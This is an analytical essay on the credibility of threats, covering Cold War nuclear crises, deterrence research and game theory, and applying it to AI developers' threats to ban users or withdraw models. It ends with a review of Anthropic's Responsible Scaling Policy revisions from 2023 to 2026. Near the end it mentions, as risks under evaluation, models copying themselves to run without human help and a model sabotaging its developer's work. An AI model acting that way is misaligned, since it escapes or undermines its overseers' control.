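The Chinese leaders had considered the risk of an American nuclear attack and gone ahead anyway. In early September Zhou told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that if the Americans used only tactical nuclear weapons, China did not expect the Soviet Union to join in. Kulacki suggests Mao and Zhou thought even a tactical strike unlikely, because it would bring worldwide condemnation and would not win the war. They were also careful to avoid American casualties. Eisenhower's orders show they had judged him correctly on Quemoy, but left open a wider response if the fighting spread toward Taiwan.

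### Hungary and Berlin

The United States had a very large nuclear advantage in 1956, but this did not protect Hungary because the United States had never offered to defend it. Eisenhower's party had promised in 1952 to work for the liberation of Eastern Europe. But when Hungarians rose against their Communist government in October 1956, Dulles tried to reassure Moscow by publicly declaring that the United States did not see the countries of the region as potential military allies. According to the surviving notes of the Soviet leaders' meeting on October 31, Khrushchev argued that withdrawal would look like weakness and predicted that there would be no big war. Soviet troops crushed the uprising in November.

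That same week the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, which had invaded Egypt to seize the Suez Canal. The political scientists Downes and Glaser call this a bluff and do not count it as a successful threat. Britain and France did withdraw, but they were also under heavy financial and diplomatic pressure from the United States.

Berlin was different because American troops were already there. The western half of the city lay deep inside East Germany, where NATO could not hope to win a conventional battle. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to leave. He backed the demand by testing nuclear weapons and stationing nuclear missiles in East Germany. Washington replied that it would not be forced out, even at the risk of general war. Eisenhower refused to enlarge the army for the crisis, agreed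 to talks, and let the deadline pass.

Khrushchev renewed the demand in 1961, after John F. Kennedy became president, and resumed nuclear testing that autumn. The Western garrisons stayed. On August 13 East Germany began closing the border around West Berlin, and it soon built the Wall. The Wall stopped East Germans from leaving but took no ground from the Western powers, so it did not cross the line Washington had promised to defend. Kennedy did not use force against it.

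Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet leadership records for *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), report that in May 1961 Khrushchev put the chance of avoiding war at more than 95%. He was willing to press hard at that level of risk, but he never ordered his army to take West Berlin, which it could have done within days. In a National Security Council discussion that the State Department has published, Dulles had once said that America's alliances marked out the areas it would hold "even at the risk of general war". He thought the policy was generally adequate except, perhaps, in Asia and the Middle East. The crises largely support this view. The threat seems to have been most believable in Europe, where the United States had troops and a treaty, and least believable over small islands and colonial wars.

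### Counting attacks that never happened

Even this judgment depends on guessing why some attacks never came. Failed deterrence leaves a war to study, but the absence of an attack could mean either that deterrence worked or that the other side never meant to attack.

Suppose a government threatens 100 rivals. Sixty never intended to attack, 30 give up the idea because of the threat, and 10 attack anyway. A historian who studies only the wars would count 10 failures and no successes. An official who counts every rival that did not attack, as Dulles did, would claim 90 successes. The threat worked on 30 of the 40 rivals who wanted to attack, or 75%, but nobody can calculate that figure without knowing how many of the 90 peaceful rivals had wanted to attack. A developer that sees little misuse after issuing a warning has the same problem, because it does not know how many users intended misuse.

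In 1984 the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tried to measure deterrence by collecting 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state seemed about to attack another and a third state threatened to defend it. Deterrence succeeded in 31 of them, or 57%. The defender's nuclear weapons made little difference. The local balance of forces and the defender's trade and military ties with the threatened state mattered more. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later rejected most of the cases, often because they found no evidence that the supposed attacker had intended to attack. The success rate therefore depends heavily on judging intentions correctly.

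Demands that a rival change course, which political scientists call compellent threats, are easier to count because everyone can see whether the rival complies. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 such threats from 1918 to 2001, covering 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and those without them 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16% of the time.

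After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that demands succeeded 29% of the time with nuclear weapons and 41% without. The difference could be due to chance, so these figures do not show that nuclear weapons make demands less effective. They conclude that nuclear weapons bring no visible advantage. Nuclear states also made a show of force about as often as other states, 78% of the time against 74%, so having the bomb did not seem to make them bolder.

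Success rates can mislead if stronger states ask for more. The political science blog Duck of Minerva gives the example of strong states that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. If each side gets its way half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for a related bias and found that 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. This is evidence against the idea that nuclear states picked the hardest disputes, but it does not measure how much they asked for in each one.

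Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, reached a different result. He studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the entries in the crisis data he used contain no coercive threat, and that the data can count a military victory as a successful threat.

Most of the demands in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser found nuclear threats in only six of the roughly fifty made by nuclear states. Their list contains ten nuclear demands since 1945, of which three succeeded: the American demands that Japan surrender in 1945 and that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Khrushchev's demands over Berlin are among the failures. Ten cases are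 too few for a reliable success rate. Neither study directly tests the policy that Dulles announced, since the American threats over Taiwan are classed as deterrence and left out. The evidence bears mainly on his claim about Korea, because there he said that a threat had made China change course.

### Whether Eisenhower meant it

Historians also disagree about whether Eisenhower would have carried out the threat in a major war. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), takes the war plans at face value. In December 1954 NATO adopted a strategy that relied on immediate, large-scale nuclear attack, and it depended on hitting Soviet forces before they could launch a similar attack on the West. Trachtenberg argues that Eisenhower understood this and was prepared to strike first once he judged war unavoidable. Eisenhower also authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons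 in an emergency, which would be hard to explain if he was bluffing.

In *Destroying the Village* (1998), Campbell Craig argues that Eisenhower came to see thermonuclear war as senseless and set out to avoid it. Eisenhower told his advisers that any war with the Soviet Union would become total, and he resisted their requests for forces to fight limited ones. On Craig's reading, he did this deliberately, and the policy restrained his own government as much as it threatened Moscow. If his advisers had no small war to recommend in a crisis, they would choose to compromise rather than destroy the world.

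Both accounts can be partly right, because much of Trachtenberg's evidence concerns a Soviet attack on Western Europe, while Craig's concerns how Eisenhower kept crises from reaching that point. Eisenhower's patience over Berlin fits Craig's account. The 1958 Taiwan crisis fits it less well, because he avoided nuclear war there by using a limited conventional option, the Navy's help with supplies. He could not have said openly that the plans were meant to make war unthinkable, since the threat would then have lost its force. The written record would therefore look much the same whether or not he meant to carry out the threat.

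### Dulles's doubts and flexible response

Dulles moved away from his own policy. In March 1955 he said in public that the new weapons could bring victory without harming civilians. In 1957 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that smaller nuclear weapons might make it possible to confine the damage to limited targets. By 1958 he was telling colleagues that the United States had to be able to fight "defensive wars which do not involve the total defeat of the enemy". During the Quemoy crisis that September, he asked the military chiefs whether it was sensible to rely on nuclear weapons if the world's reaction would prevent their use. In October he told Chiang that any atomic weapon able to destroy the guns facing Quemoy would be as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that using it there would kill millions.

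Kennedy adopted the alternative, which became known as flexible response. Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, had made much the same case against massive retaliation as the critics of 1954. Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted forces that could answer an attack on a similar scale.

This required more money and soldiers, as Dulles had said it would. During the Berlin crisis in July 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.2 billion for defense and proposed to increase the Army from 875,000 men to about a million. The change also worried European allies, who feared that if the Americans were preparing to fight a long conventional war in Europe, they might be less willing to risk their own cities to prevent one. NATO did not formally adopt flexible response until 1967, the year after France left its military command.

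Under the new strategy, NATO planned to resist a Soviet attack with conventional forces, then escalate in steps that might include a few nuclear strikes, and finally launch a general nuclear attack. Its planners expected that Soviet numbers might overwhelm the conventional defense, so they still relied on a threat that was doubtful because carrying it out would be disastrous. Larger conventional forces also made it easier to fight in places Eisenhower had stayed out of. By 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam, though the size of its army was only one of many reasons they were there.

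## Why a doubtful threat can still deter

A threat that its maker probably wouldn't carry out can still deter if the punishment is severe enough, because the chance of punishment times the loss only has to exceed the gain. Suppose an attacker values a province at 1 and its losses in a nuclear war at 1,000. Any chance of war above 1 in 1,000 makes the attack a bad bet. The attacker can be 99% sure that the protector is bluffing and still have good reason not to attack.

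If the loss were only 2, the chance of punishment would have to exceed one half. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives lower thresholds because he assumes that the punished party also loses the prize. With a prize of 1 and a loss of X, the chance then has to exceed 1/(1 + X), which is 1 in 1,001 for the nuclear war and 1 in 3 for the loss of 2. But someone who completes a fraud before the developer acts keeps the proceeds, so the higher thresholds fit AI misuse better.

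Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener, who must therefore make them plausible enough to work. A nuclear threat could deter even if it was very unlikely to be carried out, because the loss would be so large. Losing access to software is a smaller loss, so a threat to withdraw it must be more plausible. The user in the earlier game refrained only if he put the chance of withdrawal above 0.4, and a user who can switch to another company's model has much less to lose than he did.

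The nuclear arithmetic overstates how well such threats work. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of war were always enough to deter, China would probably not have shelled Quemoy in 1958. An attacker can also use salami tactics, taking steps so small that each barely changes the risk. Suppose an islet is worth 0.1, war would be a loss of 1,000, and seizing the islet adds 1 in 20,000 to the chance of war. The expected loss is 0.05, so the attacker takes the islet. Nobody can measure such chances, and a government that wants the islet can easily persuade itself that there is no risk.

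### Giving up the choice

A threatener can make punishment more likely by giving up his own chance to back down. Schelling's example is a driver who speeds up until he can't stop. The other driver, if he sees this, has to give way. Schelling borrowed the legal idea of the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident, and advised the threatener to leave that chance to his opponent. American troops in Europe left that chance to the Soviet Union. They were too few to defeat the Soviet army but could not get out of its way, so an attack on Europe would have involved the United States whether it wanted to fight or not. A threatener can also hand the decision to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat and loses nothing by doing so.

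Devices that take away the threatener's choice fail if the opponent doesn't learn of them in time. The opponent may be out of reach, or may already have made the same kind of commitment, in which case neither side can back down. The threatener also loses the chance to correct a mistake.

Dividing the punishment into small steps is safer. Schelling considered a donor that threatens to end all aid to a country if it misuses the aid. The break would hurt both governments so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and after the first few cuts the recipient has reason to expect more. This also helps against salami tactics, since each small violation brings its own punishment. The method only works with a punishment that can be divided, so an AI developer could apply it by limiting an account but not by withdrawing a model.

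Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, took the idea of giving up the choice of whether to retaliate to its extreme in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, which Air Force Magazine excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, buried deep underground and costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. To deter smaller offences, the United States could publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would set off the device at the first violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and each code would probably begin by forbidding the other side to have a doomsday machine.

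Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he helped to found. The doomsday machine was not controllable, because if deterrence broke down it would kill everyone and nobody could intervene. Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather make concessions close to surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. He had been wary of discussing the machine in case some colonel drew up a formal requirement for it, but he found that everyone rejected it.

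The Soviet Union later set up a system known as Dead Hand to ensure retaliation even if an American attack destroyed Moscow. It kept the system secret, which weakened it as a deterrent, as Ellsberg argued in a book outlined in *The Doomsday Machine Summary*. Stanley Kubrick had already based the plot of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) on the same mistake. An AI developer would face a milder form of Kahn's problem if it set its model to shut down automatically after any serious misuse, because a single criminal or competitor could then switch the model off for everyone.

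### Leaving something to chance

Schelling also saw how someone could use the risk of a disaster that he would never choose. He wrote that a threatener must usually say he will act, because saying only that he may act admits that he still has a choice, and the opponent can guess what he will choose. The exception is a situation that the threatener does not fully control. If a man threatens to overturn a rowing boat unless his companion rows, the companion won't believe him, because the man would drown too. But if he starts rocking the boat, both of them might drown, and the companion can end that risk by rowing.

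Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, where a person may slip despite his best efforts. Someone roped to an opponent can frighten him by moving a little way down. In a retelling on History News Network, two people on a cliff compete for a prize, which one wins if the other gives in. Neither would jump, but one can start dancing toward the edge, and he wins if he will accept a higher risk of falling than the other will.

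For governments, a limited war creates this kind of risk. Once troops are fighting, a false alarm, a misread signal or a panicked officer could start a larger war that neither government wants. Schelling therefore thought the threat of a limited war could deter even when the side making it had little hope of winning. He compared Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each with its own chance of setting off a general war. He also applied the idea to Quemoy, where China or the Soviet Union might have held back because nobody could be sure the fighting would stay small. China took care to avoid American casualties in 1958, which is consistent with that explanation but also with simple caution.

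Schelling worked out when a partial risk is worth threatening. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the threat succeeds and loses Y if he has to punish. Let P be the chance that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size, such as his having misjudged the opponent. If he commits to punishing with probability π, his expected payoff is 1 − P − PπY. For the threat to deter at all, π must be above 1/(1 + X), where X is the opponent's loss if punished. It must also be below (1 − P)/(PY), or he would do better to make no threat.

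The table applies these limits to two invented cases, each with a 10% chance that the threat fails. Losses are given as multiples of what each side would gain by getting its way. In the nuclear case, each side would lose 1,000. In the other, the user would lose 2 and the developer 100 from withdrawal.

| Threat | Lowest chance that deters | Highest chance worth threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.001 | 0.009 |
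| Withdrawal of a model | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Threatening certain nuclear war would give the threatener an expected loss of about 99, but threatening a 0.002 chance of war would give an expected gain of 0.7. No probability works for the developer's threat of withdrawal, because any chance high enough to deter the user is higher than the developer can sensibly risk.

Schelling pointed out that the calculation depends on a simplification. He divided burglars into those who steal for money, whom the threat deters, and those who steal for fun, whom it does not. If people instead differ by degree, a larger chance of punishment deters more of them. He also noted that some risks begin as soon as the threat is made. For example, the boat may tip over before the companion reaches the oars.

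A developer usually can't create a risk that events will force it to carry out its threat, because its managers decide whether to withdraw the model. Users would find the decision harder to predict if someone outside the company could force it.

### Paying a price for backing down

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may suffer for it at home. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, called this harm audience costs. In his model, two leaders in a crisis repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down harms a leader more the longer the public confrontation lasts. Suppose conceding would do a leader 6 units of harm and war would do him 10, so he would concede. If his voters would add 5 units for retreating from a public threat, conceding would do him 11 units of harm, and he would fight. An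 opponent who understands this has reason to give way. Fearon concluded that democracies should be less likely to back down than governments with weaker domestic audiences.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) later distinguished this method, which he called tying hands, from sinking costs. A government that ties its hands will be worse off if it later backs down. A government sinks costs when it pays in advance, for example by mobilising troops, and that money is spent whatever it does next. The spending can still persuade an opponent, because a government that was only bluffing would be less willing to pay.

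Audience costs are hard to observe. If they were large, leaders would foresee them and never back down after making a threat, so nobody would see voters impose them. This problem led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science, according to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018).

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the histories of crises since 1945 for cases in which voters punished a leader for backing down from a threat, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to trap themselves. One of their examples is Dulles's wording of 1954, which left plenty of room for retreat. Voters cared more about what the policy achieved than about whether the leader had kept his word, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader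 for failing to use it. The few leaders who were punished faced voters who had wanted a hard line before any threat was made. Snyder and Borghard also doubted that authoritarian opponents understood this pressure from voters, which can't deter an opponent who doesn't understand it.

Their evidence counts against audience costs as a common source of credibility, though it can't rule out cases in which fear of voters kept a leader from bluffing at all. A developer faces a more basic difficulty because its largest audience, its customers, would be relieved if it broke a promise to withdraw the model. Only people who wanted the withdrawal, such as regulators or some of its staff, would have a reason to punish the company for backing down.

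### Seeming irrational

A threat that no sensible person would carry out is more believable if the threatener doesn't seem sensible. Schelling imagined a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A calmer threatener might pretend to want revenge whatever the harm to himself, or to badly underestimate that harm. Schelling admitted that sophisticated people find this hard to fake, and that truly vengeful people are the most convincing.

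The tactic also damages the promise in every deterrent threat to leave the other side alone if it behaves. An opponent who thinks the threatener is mad may strike first because he doubts that obedience will save him. He can also act irrational himself by pretending not to understand the threat. Schelling observed that threats often do not work on madmen and small children. A company has more to lose from this tactic than most threateners, because few businesses would build on a model whose owner seemed willing to shut it down in a rage.

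### A reputation for toughness

A punishment that hurts the punisher can still make sense if it deters others who are watching. Selten tested this idea by imagining a chain store with a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open. The chain earns 5 in a town with no rival, 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it starts a price war. The rival earns 1 by staying out, 2 by sharing and 0 in a price war. If there were only one town, the chain would share, so the rival would open.

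The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains why, by backward induction, the chain won't fight even the first of 20 rivals. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares, whatever it did before. The last rival knows this and opens. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't scare him off, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and every earlier one. All 20 rivals open, and the chain earns 40. If it fought the first rival, frightened away the next 16 and shared with the last three, it would earn 86.

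Hardly anyone would expect a real chain to follow backward induction. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called this disagreement between theory and expected behavior "disturbing" and thought that explaining people's behavior would require a theory of limited rationality.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, offered a different answer in 1982. They kept the players rational but made the rivals slightly unsure what the chain prefers. Suppose the rivals see a 1% chance that the chain is tough, meaning it would rather fight than share. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight, because the rivals can't tell it from a tough one as long as it does, but would know it wasn't tough if it shared even once.

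In the Kreps and Wilson approach, even a small suspicion that the chain is tough can deter rivals when many towns remain. With these payoffs, a rival stays out if he puts the chance of a price war above one half. Only a tough chain would fight in the last town, so the last rival stays out if he thinks the chain is more likely tough than not. In the nineteenth town, an ordinary chain fights just often enough that a price war there raises the last rival's suspicion to one half. This makes the chance of a price war in the nineteenth town twice the suspicion that rivals had beforehand, so the nineteenth rival stays out if his suspicion is above 1/4. The threshold halves with each earlier town, to 1/8, then 1/16, and reaches 1/128 with seven towns to go.

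A suspicion of 1% is above 1/128, so the first 14 rivals stay out and the chain has no need to fight until the fifteenth town. A suspicion of only 1 in 1,000 would still keep rivals out of the first 11 towns. With 100 towns, a 1% suspicion would keep them out of the first 94, so a rational chain can also be tough until close to the end.

This requires that the chain be tested repeatedly, that later rivals can see how it responded to earlier ones, and that the end of the series be far off. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) stress that fighting is worthwhile because there are many potential rivals. They also show that with an endless series of rivals, the threat can be credible even if no one doubts the chain's nature, although many other outcomes are then possible.

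Nuclear retaliation does not meet these conditions, because no government could fight a few nuclear wars to convince later opponents that it would fight another. Governments faced smaller crises more often, but the stakes were too low for their conduct to reveal much about what they would do in the largest war. Withdrawing a model is also too rare and expensive to repeat just to build a reputation. Developers ban accounts by the million, but other users seldom see the bans, so a developer that wants them to build its reputation has to publicize them.

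### Whether a threatener can mean it

*The Toxin Puzzle*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), gives a reason to doubt that a threatener can avoid all these devices by sincerely deciding to carry out the threat. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfect brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. If you have it, you will be paid tomorrow morning, and you can keep the money even if you never drink the toxin.

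By tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You know that already, so you can't intend tonight to do it. Planning to form the intention and drop it later doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also forbids making a bet, hiring a hypnotist or arranging any other outside incentive. Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under our control, because reasons for acting constrain them much as evidence constrains beliefs.

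He had made a similar argument about deterrence in a 1978 article. A government may have an excellent reason to intend nuclear retaliation, because the intention could prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating may achieve nothing. A rational government that foresees this may be unable to form the intention, however useful it would be. Alfred Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), observed that most writers on the puzzle had asked which intentions are rational, and argued that it also raises questions about what intending is. The philosopher David Gauthier defended the opposite conclusion about deterrence, arguing that if adopting the intention was the best policy overall, a rational person carries it out even when the act itself looks pointless.

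Gauthier's view would make many costly threats credible, but only to opponents who believed that the threatener held it. On Kavka's view, the threatener has to change his incentives or bluff. Bluffing is easier in real life than in the puzzle, because opponents have no brain scanner. But a government or company consists of many people, any of whom may reveal that its leaders are bluffing.

### What an exposed bluff costs

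In the chain-store model, a single retreat is very expensive. Suppose the first rival opens despite the 1% suspicion. If the chain fights, it earns nothing in that town, 5 in each of the next 13, and on average the equivalent of 2 in each of the last six, for a total of 77. If it shares, every later rival opens, and its total is 40. Governments have often reasoned this way about small places, fearing that giving up one would invite an attack on the next. The same reasoning would apply to a developer if breaking a promise to withdraw a model led users to conclude that its other warnings were empty too.

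Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found that German leaders in the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance rather than by whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats while the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press also found that American and British officials considered Khrushchev's threats more credible as Soviet power grew between 1958 and 1962, even though he repeatedly backed down during the Berlin crises. The same officials worried constantly about their own reputations. In a comment reprinted in Marquez's *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"* (2014), Press said that others will believe a country that has the power and the interest to act, even if it has bluffed before.

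War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* objects that past behaviour can influence leaders without appearing in their discussions. They may call an opponent determined, or assume that it cares about a place, because of what it did there earlier. This is a fair criticism of evidence drawn from what leaders said to one another, but it explains the Berlin case less well, because Soviet credibility rose despite repeated retreats that should have lowered it. Paul Huth, who helped collect the 54 deterrence cases, concluded in 1997 that past conduct matters most when it involved the same opponent or the same region.

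The chain-store model and Press's evidence can be reconciled. Reputation matters in the model because the rivals don't know whether the chain would rather fight or share the market. Officials watching Berlin could count missiles and divisions and see what each side had at stake, so they learned little from an old bluff. An exposed bluff should therefore do little to weaken a developer's threat to ban accounts, since users can see that a ban costs the company almost nothing. It would do more to weaken a threat of withdrawal, because users can believe that threat only if they think the company cares more about misuse than its finances suggest.

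## Anthropic's promise to pause or withdraw its models, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published one of the most detailed promises by any developer to stop its own work, and has rewritten it several times. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. "Scaling" means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. The company promised to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever it could build stronger models than it could make safe.

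The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic described as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory safety levels for dangerous germs, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until criminals were unlikely to be able to steal it, and not to release it until experts had tried hard to get its help with causing a catastrophe and failed.

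Anthropic planned to test each model during training, every time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the abilities that worried the company. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the warning proved false, it could resume training after writing better tests. If the model was close to having those abilities, training would wait until the safeguards were ready. If the model already had them, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

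Anthropic promised much less about models already on sale. If it found that a released model was more dangerous than its tests had shown, it would stop supplying new customers and check whether existing uses posed serious risks. It expected that it would usually not need to withdraw the model. Even in an emergency, it would work on the minimum extra safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

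### When Anthropic would have withdrawn a model

Anthropic made its plainest promise to withdraw models in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025. The promise applied if Anthropic decided that a model needed level 3 safeguards but could not put them in place immediately. A model needed them if, for example, it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell below this threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

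The company would then look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching users to a weaker model for certain subjects. Of the measures that were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. It would "de-deploy the model" only if none of them worked, and would then offer a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. If the weights were not protected well enough against theft, it would delete them. Anthropic added that these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

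Misuse did not by itself require Anthropic to pause or withdraw a model. If a criminal used a model to help plan an attack, Anthropic could ban him and keep selling the model as long as its safeguards still met the standard. But it would have to withdraw a model that nobody had misused if it had no way to protect that model. An attack would require either step only if it revealed that the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic had thought and the company could not repair them.

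The pledge gave misusers almost no reason to hold back, because one user's restraint barely affects whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough.

Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. The safeguards were ready, so the company did not have to pause or withdraw anything. But version 2.2 had made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees who could steal one hardly affected that risk. That argument may be correct, but the revision shows that a company can avoid the penalty for missing a standard by changing the standard.

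### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer contained a promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic now separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans included keeping or improving its level 3 safeguards and publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It recommended that every leading developer make a strong argument that its models would not contribute to a catastrophe, but wrote of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

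The company explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party does better by carrying on although all would do better if they all stopped. It argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

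Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pauses and its rivals also hold back. It loses 20 in sales but gains 30 in harm avoided and public trust, so it comes out 10 ahead. If its rivals instead release equally dangerous models and use the time to overtake it, the developer loses 60 in sales. The pause then prevents little harm and is worth only 10, which leaves the developer 50 worse off. A promise to pause whatever rivals do is therefore credible only if they hold back.

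Anthropic repeated the argument in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), it said a pause by one company would change who led the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed. A credible slowdown would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The company noted that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". This makes a pause harder to verify than nuclear arms control, which is a reason not to rely on agreements that nobody can verify, but it does not show that a pause by a leading developer would achieve nothing.

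Supporters of the rewrite also argued that requiring a pause could make the company's account of its own models less honest. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would force the company to stop work, the people responsible for the declaration would have a strong reason to find that the model had not crossed it. Under version 2.2, those people were Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

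Anthropic's record gives this argument some support. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so it did not use the doubt to avoid the extra analysis. The temptation to do so would have been much greater if crossing the threshold had meant halting training.

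### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic did not drop every promise to delay. In an appendix to version 3.0, it set out what it would do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
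| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises are easier to believe than the old one because they apply mainly when Anthropic would lose little by keeping them. A company with a long lead can wait without losing it, and a company whose rivals are all careful is less likely to fall behind by being careful too. But Anthropic promises no delay in a close race in which even one rival is careless, which is the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

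The commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, a term that Anthropic has found hard to define. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also qualify if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because AI was doing the research, but not if AI was only making up for a slowdown from other causes. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon does not count as highly capable unless it also meets one of these tests, though Anthropic still plans to guard it.

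In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate, and said this had also been true in February. By July the appendix contained the stronger statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or release in other cases to make its models safer. Anthropic could still keep that commitment if it considered a pause and decided against it.

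### How the exception widened

Anthropic's 2023 commitment had an escape clause that let the company set it aside only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments, and would explain the case publicly as far as it could. It rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too, because that could lead to a "race to the bottom".

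By May 2025 Anthropic had accepted much of that excuse in a footnote to the policy. It might lower its requirements if another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The footnote probably dates from the large revision of October 2024, because Anthropic's list of changes includes nothing like it for either 2025 update.

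In 2026 the comparison with rivals, previously in a footnote, became a central part of the policy. Anthropic may now argue that its models add little danger compared with what other developers already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must describe the competition and explain the benefits of continuing. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees aspects of the company's governance, must also approve. These procedures make it harder to use the argument carelessly, but the company no longer has to point to an emergency or a rogue state to use it.

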